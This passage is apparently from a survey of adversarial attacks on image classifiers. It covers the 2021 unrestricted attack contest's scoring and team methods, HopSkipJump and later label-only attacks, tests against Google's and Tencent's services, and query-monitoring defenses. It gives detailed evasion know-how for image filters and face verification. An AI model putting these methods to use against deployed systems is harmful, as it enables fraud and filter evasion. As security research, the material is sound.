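FID alone would have left a loophole. An entrant could have submitted 5,000 unrelated photographs, which look natural as a set and which the models would not give the original labels. The organizers added a second measure to prevent this, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares each altered picture with its own original. It runs both through a network, here VGG, and measures the ℓ2 distance between their features at every position. It then averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers. The factor is

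S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2(c − 0.2))

where c is the LPIPS distance, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.7. A distance of up to 0.2 therefore costs nothing, while 0.7 or more gives a score of zero.

For example, an attack with a success rate of 80%, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3 scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.866 × 0.894 = 62.0. An attack with a success rate of 70%, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS distance of 0.2 scores higher, at 66.4, because it distorts the images less.

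### The human score

People decided the final. Five annotators compared each altered picture with its original and voted on whether the meaning had changed. Five annotators also rated its quality on five levels, and the organizers averaged their ratings. The final score was

final score = sum over fooled pictures of S_s × S_q/5

S_s is 1 if most annotators thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality rating. A picture that keeps its meaning and gets ratings of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 adds 3/5 = 0.6 to the score. If three annotators think the meaning has changed, the picture adds nothing.

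These were the results of the top five teams:

| Team | Success, stage 1 | Score, stage 1 | Success, stage 2 | Score, stage 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 76.6% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 80.0% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 80.0% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

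In the organizers' report, three teams give their own totals as 10,567.8 (GoodAdv), 9,081.6 (Advers) and 9,026.2 (fangzheng00). Each is five times the team's figure in the table, so the teams must have left out the division by 5.

The reported number of teams also varies. The winners, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), write in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* that they placed first among 1,559 teams, while Chen and colleagues mention 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. Teams had to register before submitting, so the larger figure probably counts registrations. If all 1,559 teams had submitted, they would have averaged fewer than two submissions each in about ten weeks.

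Chen and colleagues describe level 1 of the quality scale as the best and level 5 as the worst, but under their formula the worst pictures would then earn the most points. The results suggest that the organizers reversed the scale before using it. Dividing a final score by 1,000 times the success rate gives the average rating of the pictures that fooled the models. Advers, which allowed changes of up to 32 out of 255, succeeded on 95.48% of the final pictures and averaged 1.9. fangzheng00 allowed only 16, succeeded on 78.38% and averaged 2.3. The noisier pictures got the lower rating, so higher must mean better, which is also how Liu and colleagues read the scale.

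On the reversed scale, a picture that looks "so so" scores 3, and one whose object people can't recognize at a glance scores 2. The winning entry's pictures averaged 2.85. Pictures that lost their meaning counted as zero in that average, so the rest looked somewhat better than it suggests, but the entry still visibly damaged many of its pictures.

### Noise that transfers

AdvRandom consisted of Fangcheng Liu and Chao Zhang of Peking University and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo. Their attack combined momentum, as in MI-FGSM, with two other methods for making noise transfer, both published at CVPR 2019.

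The diverse-input method randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient computation, as Sharma and colleagues had done in GeekPwn's 2018 contest. AdvRandom applied it with a probability of 0.7. In the team's later experiments, the attack resized the picture to within 10% of the network's normal input size, added a border and scaled the result back. For example, a 224-pixel picture might be shrunk to 210 pixels, padded to 246 and scaled back to 224.

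The translation-invariant method is designed to find noise that still works when the picture shifts by a few pixels. Computing gradients on many shifted copies would be slow, but a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted picture in almost the same way. The gradient for each shifted copy is therefore roughly the original gradient, shifted, so averaging them amounts to blurring the original gradient. AdvRandom used a 5 × 5 blur, which approximates averaging the gradients from 25 copies shifted by up to two pixels in each direction. This may also explain why smoothing the gradient had helped Sharma and colleagues so much.

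With T for the random resizing, W for the blur and ∗ for applying it, the gradient becomes

vₜ = W ∗ ∇ₓJ(T(xₜ), y)

This replaces the ordinary gradient in MI-FGSM, and the attack clips the picture to the budget after each step. The team set μ, the weight of earlier gradients, to 0.8.

### A separate budget for each picture

AdvRandom's own contribution was a way to choose the size of the noise for each picture. Some pictures lie close to a decision boundary and need little noise, while others need a lot. An attacker who uses the same noise budget for all of them either damages the easy pictures unnecessarily or fails on the hard ones.

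For example, one picture might fool the target at a budget of 4 with a quality rating of 5, which would drop to 3 at a budget of 16. Another might need a budget of 16 and get a 3. A fixed budget of 4 would score 5/5 + 0 = 1 point, and a fixed budget of 16 would score 3/5 + 3/5 = 1.2. Using 4 for the first picture and 16 for the second would score 5/5 + 3/5 = 1.6.

The attacker can't check whether the target is fooled, so Liu and colleagues divided their own networks into two groups of eight. They computed the noise on the first group, the training ensemble, and used the second, the validation ensemble, as a stand-in for the target. They tried noise budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 in turn, stopping when the validation ensemble gave the true class a probability below 0.01.

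With invented probabilities, a picture of a koala might go through these steps:

| Budget | Probability of "koala" on the validation ensemble | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | Raise the budget to 6 |
| 6 | 0.38 | Raise it to 8 |
| 8 | 0.07 | Raise it to 12 |
| 12 | 0.004 | Stop and submit this picture |

In the published method, each round starts from the result of the previous one, so the noise computed at a budget of 4 is the starting point for a budget of 6. At a budget of 8, the validation ensemble may already assign the image another label. The attack continues because the target model has a different decision boundary, and a clear margin on the ensemble makes the image more likely to cross that boundary too. In the final version, a pixel that started at 120 can have any value from 108 to 132.

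The two ensembles have to differ. If they are too similar, the noise transfers between them too easily and the attack stops too soon.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, tested the idea on an Inception-ResNet v2 with budgets of up to 20. The combined attack fooled the network on 63.9% of pictures at its best fixed budget and on 69.4% with a separate budget for each picture, which also lowered the typical budget from about 8.7 to 7.4. The improvement held for three ways of dividing up the networks. In the first comparison, though, they picked the stopping threshold by checking results on the test network, which makes the adaptive version look somewhat better than it would against an unknown target.

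### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

GoodAdv, whose members came mostly from the contest's co-organizer Tsinghua University, took a different approach. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. GoodAdv multiplied the strength of each wave by a weight and converted the result back into a picture:

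x′ = Re[ F⁻¹(W · F(x)) ]

F is the Fourier transform, Re takes the real part, and W is now the map of weights. The attack adjusts W by gradient steps until the classifier makes a mistake.

A row of four pixels with the values 100, 120, 100 and 120 consists of a constant 110 and a wave that alternates between −10 and +10. Raising the weight of that wave from 1 to 1.8 gives 92, 128, 92 and 128. The row now has more contrast but the same average brightness.

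The team assumed that people are less likely to notice changes in fine detail, so the attack changes the high-frequency weights faster than the low-frequency ones. All three colour channels share one map, which limits visible colour shifts.

Blurring removes fine detail, and the organizers blurred every picture. That may be why GoodAdv succeeded on only 46% of pictures in the first stage, by far the lowest rate in the top five.

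### Perceptual losses and averaged gradients

DemiguiseWoo, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Guangzhou University, built picture quality into the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · LPIPS + φ · mean squared error

The first term measures how wrong the surrogates are, and the other two measure how far the image has moved from the original. The attack maximizes this loss, so λ and φ have to be negative for the last two terms to limit the noise, although the organizers don't mention this in their report. The team also used momentum, diverse inputs and translation-invariant smoothing, and made the noise less visible by reducing it along the edges of objects. Its surrogates were a DenseNet-201, a RepVGG, a GhostNet and a vision transformer.

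The machine score included LPIPS, so DemiguiseWoo was directly optimizing one of the contest's measures. The team also tried FID as a loss but found it less suitable.

Advers, a team from Beihang University and KAIST in South Korea, tried to reduce the noise that diverse inputs add to gradients through random resizing, since some of that noise doesn't help the attack. At every step, the team resized the picture at random nine times and averaged the nine smoothed gradients. If a pixel's gradients in three of these versions were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, their average would be 0.2, which has the same sign as most of them, while a single draw might have given −0.2. With 40 steps, this takes 360 gradient computations per picture for each surrogate.

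The team left out momentum because it found that momentum makes noise easier to see. fangzheng00, from the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army, added random rotations of up to 30 degrees to the resizing and ran 100 steps against eight networks, four of them adversarially trained.

### Why most teams stayed with bounded noise

AdvRandom, Advers and fangzheng00 set explicit ℓ∞ limits of 64, 32 and 16 respectively. DemiguiseWoo's attack took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, which in effect limited the change in any pixel value to 16.56. Zhang's *CVPR2021 Competition Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* describes the sixth-placed entry, another gradient-based transfer attack. In the top five, only GoodAdv changed pictures in a way that wasn't simply added noise. The lack of a perturbation budget still helped AdvRandom, which could go up to 64 on pictures that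 were hard to attack and stay at 4 on easy ones.

The scoring explains part of this. Advers tried several kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on ℓ∞ noise because it got the higher machine score. The human ratings had a similar bias, since the top quality level was for pictures that looked almost the same as the original. A convincing photograph of a red car repainted blue could have lost points. An attacker trying to get past a content filter wouldn't need to stay that close to the original, because nobody there would have it for comparison.

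The alternatives were also weak. Liu and colleagues computed several attacks on surrogates and tested them on the same Inception-ResNet v2:

| Attack | Success on the surrogates | Success on the test network |
|---|---|---|
| ReColor, which changes colours | 89.7% | 9.1% |
| Feature-space attack | 54.2% | 12.4% |
| Feature-space attack with momentum, diverse inputs and separate budgets | 95.5% | 58.3% |
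| AdvRandom's ℓ∞ noise | | 69.4% |

The feature-space attack changes a picture's style. One network turns the picture into features, the attack rescales the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, and a second network turns the result back into a picture. In their improved version, Liu and colleagues let each statistic grow or shrink by a factor of up to 3.5. The rescaling mostly affects colour and texture and leaves the object in place.

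A ready-made recolouring attack fooled an unknown network on only about one picture in eleven, so entrants had little reason to try one, even under friendlier scoring. But the third row suggests that nobody had yet adapted such attacks for transfer. Liu and colleagues raised the feature-space attack's success rate from 12% to 58%, largely by adding techniques that entrants were already using for noise, and published that version only after the contest.

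The choice of targets favored noise as well. Liu and colleagues ran both attacks against several other networks. These are the shares of pictures that each network still labeled correctly:

| Network | Unaltered | AdvRandom's noise | Improved feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 67.6% | 65.1% | 37.4% |
| The same with feature denoising | 72.2% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
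| ResNeXt-101 with denoising throughout | 80.3% | 78.7% | 47.8% |

EfficientNet-L2, the design of one of the second-stage targets, was more vulnerable to noise. Noise barely affected the adversarially trained networks, but they lost about 30 points to changes in style. If the contest had used adversarially trained targets, attacks on colour and texture would probably have had an advantage.

The network in the last row has the same design as Facebook and Johns Hopkins's winning defense from GeekPwn's 2018 online competition. It still resisted transferred noise very well in this test. But it had trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and the style attack lowered its accuracy more than a 40-step white-box PGD attack at 4/255, which left it with 52.2% accuracy. Denoising blocks gave little extra protection against changes in style. With or without them, the ResNet-152 kept about 55% of the accuracy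 it had on unaltered pictures.

### Machine scores against human scores

AdvRandom led the top five in both the second stage and the final, but the order below it changed. GoodAdv beat DemiguiseWoo and Advers in the final, although its machine score was 57.32 and theirs were 63.31 and 66.27. On machine scores alone, GoodAdv would have come fourth at best and won $3,000 instead of $10,000.

GoodAdv came close to winning by fooling the models more often than AdvRandom, which stayed ahead because its pictures looked better. According to Liu and colleagues, the best average quality rating after their own was fangzheng00's 2.3. GoodAdv's rating can't have been higher, so GoodAdv needed a success rate of at least 92% to reach 2,114 points. AdvRandom's success rate in the final works out at about 78%. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of most of its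 pictures, but the published numbers don't support this.

Dividing each second-stage score by the success rate leaves the part that came from FID and LPIPS, which can be set against the human ratings:

| Team | FID and LPIPS factors combined, stage 2 | Average human rating, final |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 0.91 | 2.85 |
| Advers | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 0.83 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| GoodAdv | 0.75 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
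| fangzheng00 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

AdvRandom ranked first on both the machine measures and the human ratings, but the other four teams ranked in nearly opposite order on the two. Advers tied for second on the machine measures but had the lowest human rating, while fangzheng00 was last on the machine measures and second in the human ratings. DemiguiseWoo's perceptual loss gave it no visible advantage over Advers on the machine measures, even though these included LPIPS.

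This is weaker evidence against FID and LPIPS than it looks, because teams could change their attacks before the final. Advers's success rate rose from 80.0% to 95.5% between the two stages, and GoodAdv's rose from 76% to at least 92%, while AdvRandom's fell by about five points. Some teams may have accepted more visible noise to succeed more often. The organizers could have settled the question by calculating FID and LPIPS for the pictures the annotators rated, but they published no machine scores for the final.

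## What became of the attack methods outside the contests

Decision-based and transfer attacks predate the contests of 2018 to 2021, since the Boundary Attack and the momentum method both date from 2017. Entrants made these attacks more efficient and combined them with other techniques. Outside the contests, the next big step for decision-based attacks was HopSkipJump, which appeared about five months after the Adversarial Vision Challenge ended.

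### Estimating a gradient from labels

The Boundary Attack throws away every random step after which the model gives the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failed steps as well, because a failure also shows where the boundary lies. Their attack needs only labels and no surrogate model. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a picture that the model mislabels and search along the line to the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture x is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
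2. Make B copies of x, add a tiny change of length δ in a random direction u to each, and query the model's label for every copy.
3. Combine the answers into one direction, g.
4. Move x along g, halving the step until the model mislabels the result, then go back to step 1.

The direction in step 3 is

g = (1/B) · Σ φ_b · u_b

where φ_b is +1 if the model mislabels copy b and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, and the model mislabels everything to the right of a vertical boundary. The attack tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The first two fool the model and the other two fail. Reversing the two failures and averaging all four gives (0.7, −0.1), which is about eight degrees from the true direction of straight right.

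This works only close to the boundary, because anywhere else the model would give the same answer for every copy. The search in step 1 never ends exactly on the boundary, so one answer is usually more common than the other. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each one. If 80 of 100 copies fool the model, the average is 0.6, so each success counts as 0.4 and each failure as −1.6. The 20 failures then have the same total weight as the 80 successes.

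HopSkipJump uses 100 copies in the first round, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. Five rounds take 838 copies, plus 20 to 26 queries for each boundary search, depending on the size of the picture. The attack could have finished about five rounds under the 2018 contest's limit of 1,000 queries.

### HopSkipJump on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which measures how far away the boundary is in a given direction and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. These are the median ℓ2 distances on an ordinary ResNet-50, for 100 ImageNet pictures with values scaled from 0 to 1:

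| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

On pictures of this size, a distance of 9.75 means changing every value by about 6 out of 255, and a distance of 72 means changing every value by about 47. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump could therefore find fairly faint untargeted perturbations, but its targeted ones were still obvious.

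Chen and colleagues also write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The white-box distance they use, 0.96, comes from a targeted attack, which is a much harder task. Targeted HopSkipJump didn't come close to that distance within 25,000 queries.

It's less clear that HopSkipJump improved on the best 2018 entries for targeted attacks. Brunner and colleagues, whose biased Boundary Attack took second place in the targeted track, counted an ImageNet attack as successful if the distance was at most 0.05 per pixel value. After 5,000 queries, 48% had succeeded, so their median distance was only slightly above 0.05. HopSkipJump's median of 38.79 is equivalent to 0.10 per value, about twice as much. The comparison is rough because the two groups attacked different networks. Brunner and colleagues also started from the target-class picture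 closest to the original, while Chen and colleagues started from a random one.

Without a surrogate, Brunner and colleagues' biased attack succeeded on 46% of ImageNet pictures after 5,000 queries and 80% after 15,000, compared with 48% and 85% with one. For ImageNet, these figures don't support Chen and colleagues' objection that the attack relies on perturbations transferring from a surrogate.

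HopSkipJump's reported distances may also be smaller than it could achieve against real services. By default, δ, the total size of the change to each copy, is the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 9.75, δ is about a sixtieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record for a single value. A service that accepts only such files would receive almost identical copies, so the attacker would have to use larger changes and would get a less accurate direction.

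### Successors that use fewer queries

HopSkipJump soon became the standard comparison for new attacks. *GeoDA* (2020) describes it as the state-of-the-art baseline, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still includes it in its comparisons. Some successors do not estimate a gradient. *Triangle Attack* (2021) picks a random plane through the original picture and the current adversarial one, then searches that plane for a third picture that forms a triangle with them and fools the model.

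Comparisons between these attacks depend heavily on the setup. *SurFree* (2020) starts every attack from the same adversarial picture, because an attack with a closer starting point would have an advantage. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) includes the evolutionary attack, a close relative of csy530216's entry in the 2018 contest. In its ImageNet tests, however, it turns off the option to draw noise on a smaller grid. This option had cut the attack's error by a factor of five on face recognition, so the results probably understate what the contest method could do.

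Recent work concentrates on targeted attacks with few queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports results after 500 queries. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) test budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries and argue that earlier work put too little effort into finding a good first direction.

GuidedRay moves every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, in the direction of the corresponding value in a picture of the target class. If the original has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and the target picture has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, the directions are up, down and up. With r = 0.1, the altered values are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Because the attack ignores the sizes of the differences between the two pictures, it may not reach the target class at any value of r.

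On an ImageNet network, directions taken from a picture of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from pictures of other classes. An attacker therefore has to try several directions, and very similar ones tend to fail together. GuidedRay makes varied versions of the target pictures and tests each resulting direction with one query. Once it finds a direction that works, it flips blocks of signs in that direction and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. Yuan and colleagues report higher success rates than five other attacks at every budget they tested, including against networks trained with TRADES.

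Researchers now commonly limit attacks to as few as 1,000 queries, the limit used in the 2018 contest. The contest may have encouraged this change, but Chen and colleagues justify low limits by the cost of queries and the caps that online services set.

The contest's idea of combining queries with surrogates has also lasted. Yuan and colleagues list several recent attacks that use a surrogate model or its gradients to guide label-only queries, much as Brunner and Diehl's attack did. GuidedRay itself uses no surrogate.

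*PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to randomized models, which the 2018 rules excluded. A random answer near the decision boundary can misdirect an attack that relies on single labels.

### Tests on commercial services

Brunner and colleagues tried their attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. They didn't know its full list of labels, so they wrote their own rule for success. When they tried to get a photograph of a person labeled as a bear, the top label had to contain the word "bear", and no label could contain words such as "face", "skin" or "person". After 346 queries, the service labeled the altered photograph "Bear" with 65% confidence.

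In a second example, they removed "pedestrian" and related labels from a street scene with exactly 1,000 queries. They judged that an unsuspecting viewer would not notice either perturbation, although the one in the bear picture was still visible. The two examples show that the attack can work on such a service, but not how often it succeeds.

Dong and colleagues tested the evolutionary attack on face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. They first attacked three published models with 500 pairs of photographs of different people, altering one photograph in each pair until the model accepted the pair as a match. After 5,000 queries to ArcFace, one of these models, the evolutionary attack's mean squared error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the Boundary Attack's was 9.2 × 10⁻³, about 77 times as large.

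They then attacked a face verification service from the Chinese company Tencent. The service returns a similarity score, and the researchers counted a score above 90 as a match. They used ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries for each:

| Attack | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary attack | 2.54 × 10⁻³ |
| Boundary Attack | 1.63 × 10⁻² |
| Opt | 1.71 × 10⁻² |

A fourth method failed to produce an adversarial picture within the limit. The evolutionary attack again did best, but the service was much harder to fool than the published models. An error of 2.54 × 10⁻³ corresponds to a typical change of about 13 out of 255 per pixel value. On the published models, the same number of queries had reduced the change to between 1 and 1.6. The threshold of 90 may have been stricter than the ones for those models, or the service may have processed the pictures in a way that weakened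 the perturbations.

Dong did most of this work as an intern at Tencent's AI laboratory, where several of his co-authors worked. Even so, the test showed directly that a contest entrant's method could work on a commercial system. IYSWIM had already shown this for a single face by attacking Amazon's service at GeekPwn.

### Defenses that remember earlier queries

All attacks that search by querying have to send the model many similar pictures. HopSkipJump sends at least 100 nearly identical ones per round. A service that records recent queries can look for this pattern and block the account, without having to decide whether any single picture is adversarial.

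Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested three such detectors on CIFAR-10. Each compared a new query with the previous 50. The simplest raised an alarm if every pixel value was within 8/255 of its value in an earlier query. The other two, one of them a published defense called Blacklight, reduced each picture to short codes that tend to be the same for similar pictures, and raised an alarm when codes matched.

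The researchers ran Square Attack, the query-based part of AutoAttack, 100 times against each combination of network and detector. Without a detector, it succeeded every time. These are the numbers of runs in which the detector caught the attack before it succeeded:

| Detector | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel difference | 66 | 76 |
| Similarity codes | 83 | 92 |
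| Blacklight | 76 | 87 |

Detection took 17 to 34 queries on average. It seems to work well alongside adversarial training. The detectors did better with the adversarially trained network, which is harder to fool and so gives them more time to detect an attack.

Eykholt and colleagues also ran PGD against the detectors, but those results matter less because PGD needs the model's gradients. An attacker who has the gradients can usually run the model privately, without querying the service.

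These tests involved one user at a time. A real service would have to compare queries from many users, and some honest users send nearly identical pictures, such as frames from a video. Researchers have defeated such defenses too, so monitoring can't replace a robust model.

The 2018 contest excluded such defenses, so its results provide no evidence about them. Monitoring does little against transfer attacks, because the attacker can do all the searching on a surrogate model and send only the finished image.

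### Transfer attacks after the contests

Success rates for transfer attacks are hard to compare between papers, because researchers give the attacker different surrogates, training data and access to the target. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood et al. (2020) call comparisons between papers with different assumptions invalid. They tested nine recent defenses against the same attackers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and used the same basic network for every defense where they could.

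One of their attackers trained a surrogate on the original training data and labels, as most contest entrants did. The other adapted to the defense by sending the training pictures to the defended model and training the surrogate on the labels it returned. If the defended model labels a blurry cat "dog", the surrogate learns to do the same, and its decision boundaries become closer to the defended model's. Mahmood and colleagues also varied how much of the training data this second attacker had, from all of it down to 1%.

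Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. Most of the nine came from leading conferences, and their original papers concentrated on white-box attacks. The contests' defense tracks concentrated on black-box attacks, and a defense that passes one kind of test can still fail the other.

Researchers have since added further parts to the combined recipe from the 2021 unrestricted contest, including Admix, which mixes a little of another picture into the input before computing each gradient. Liu and colleagues, the contest's winners, tested it on Inception-ResNet v2 with a separate noise limit for each picture. Random resizing and gradient smoothing alone succeeded on 67.9% of pictures. Adding momentum raised this to 69.4% with less noise, while adding Admix instead of momentum raised it to 82.5%.

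They then used the finished pictures against other networks. These are the shares that each network still labeled correctly, along with the results for their improved feature-space attack, which changes colour and texture:

| Network | Unaltered | Noise with momentum | Noise with Admix | Colour and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Tiny, a vision transformer | 96.7% | 44.5% | 26.3% | 33.6% |
| Swin-L, a larger vision transformer | 99.1% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 61.8% |
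| DeepAugment with AugMix | 96.1% | 58.9% | 41.4% | 63.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 99.9% | 87.1% | 78.1% | 43.5% |
| Network with "free" adversarial training | 77.3% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 35.1% |

Newer designs were not always safer. Noise made with momentum cut RVT-Tiny's accuracy by more than half, and noise made with Admix cut it by more than two-thirds. Swin-L may have been easier to attack because one of the surrogates was a smaller Swin network, and Liu and colleagues found that perturbations transfer well between similar designs. They also found that perturbations transfer much more easily from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round.

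The last two rows match Liu and colleagues' results for other adversarially trained networks, which resisted noise much better than changes in style. DeepAugment, which trains on heavily altered pictures that keep their meaning, lost much less accuracy to changes in style. The attackers ran these tests themselves, on pictures that nearly all the surrogates had labeled correctly.

### Do real attackers need these methods?

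Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers judge attacks too leniently and defenses too strictly. A new defense has to withstand attackers who know everything about it, while few people ask how a new attack's author would get access to a real system. Their main example is a 2023 attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. Even the weaker version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows roughly 30% of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. They estimate that a doctor who works every day would observe about 140.

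They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied a working system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Apruzzese's team found a few pages that seemed designed to fool the system, but none used a published attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

Four case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, give a similar picture. In three of them, the people who found the weakness were security researchers:

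- One team found private code and credentials of the face-recognition company Clearview AI on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used them to download the company's models.
- Another noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was including its spam model's scores in email headers. The team collected the scores, trained a surrogate on them and used it to get past the filter.
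- Kaspersky, a security company, attacked its own malware detector in the same way, using only the detector's yes-or-no answers.

In the fourth case, from 2018, two fraudsters used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to fool a Chinese face-recognition system and issue false tax invoices. A modified phone let them bypass the camera and feed the images to the software. Eykholt and colleagues count this as evasion, though they call it closer to brute force. The attack needed no gradients or carefully chosen noise.

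This evidence supports the skeptics on what criminals have done so far, at least where anyone has looked, but it is weaker evidence about what criminals could do. A successful attack that nobody notices won't appear in a catalogue, and a phisher who can get through by cropping a logo has no reason to learn a harder method. Phishers could turn to harder methods if simple tricks stop working. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that training a surrogate on a deployed system's outputs can work in practice, although neither system classified photographs. The tests on Google's and Tencent's services show that label-only attacks can work on pictures.

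Judging by the phishers' methods, the rules of the 2021 unrestricted contest were probably the closest to real attacks. Blurring and cropping fit the idea of that contest, but they would exceed almost any of the distance limits in the earlier ones.

Attacks with physical objects are harder to carry out. Before the contests began, researchers had made patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Dong and colleagues point out that designing them required white-box access to the face-recognition model. The frames also had to work when a camera photographed them. The tax fraudsters avoided that problem by bypassing the camera.
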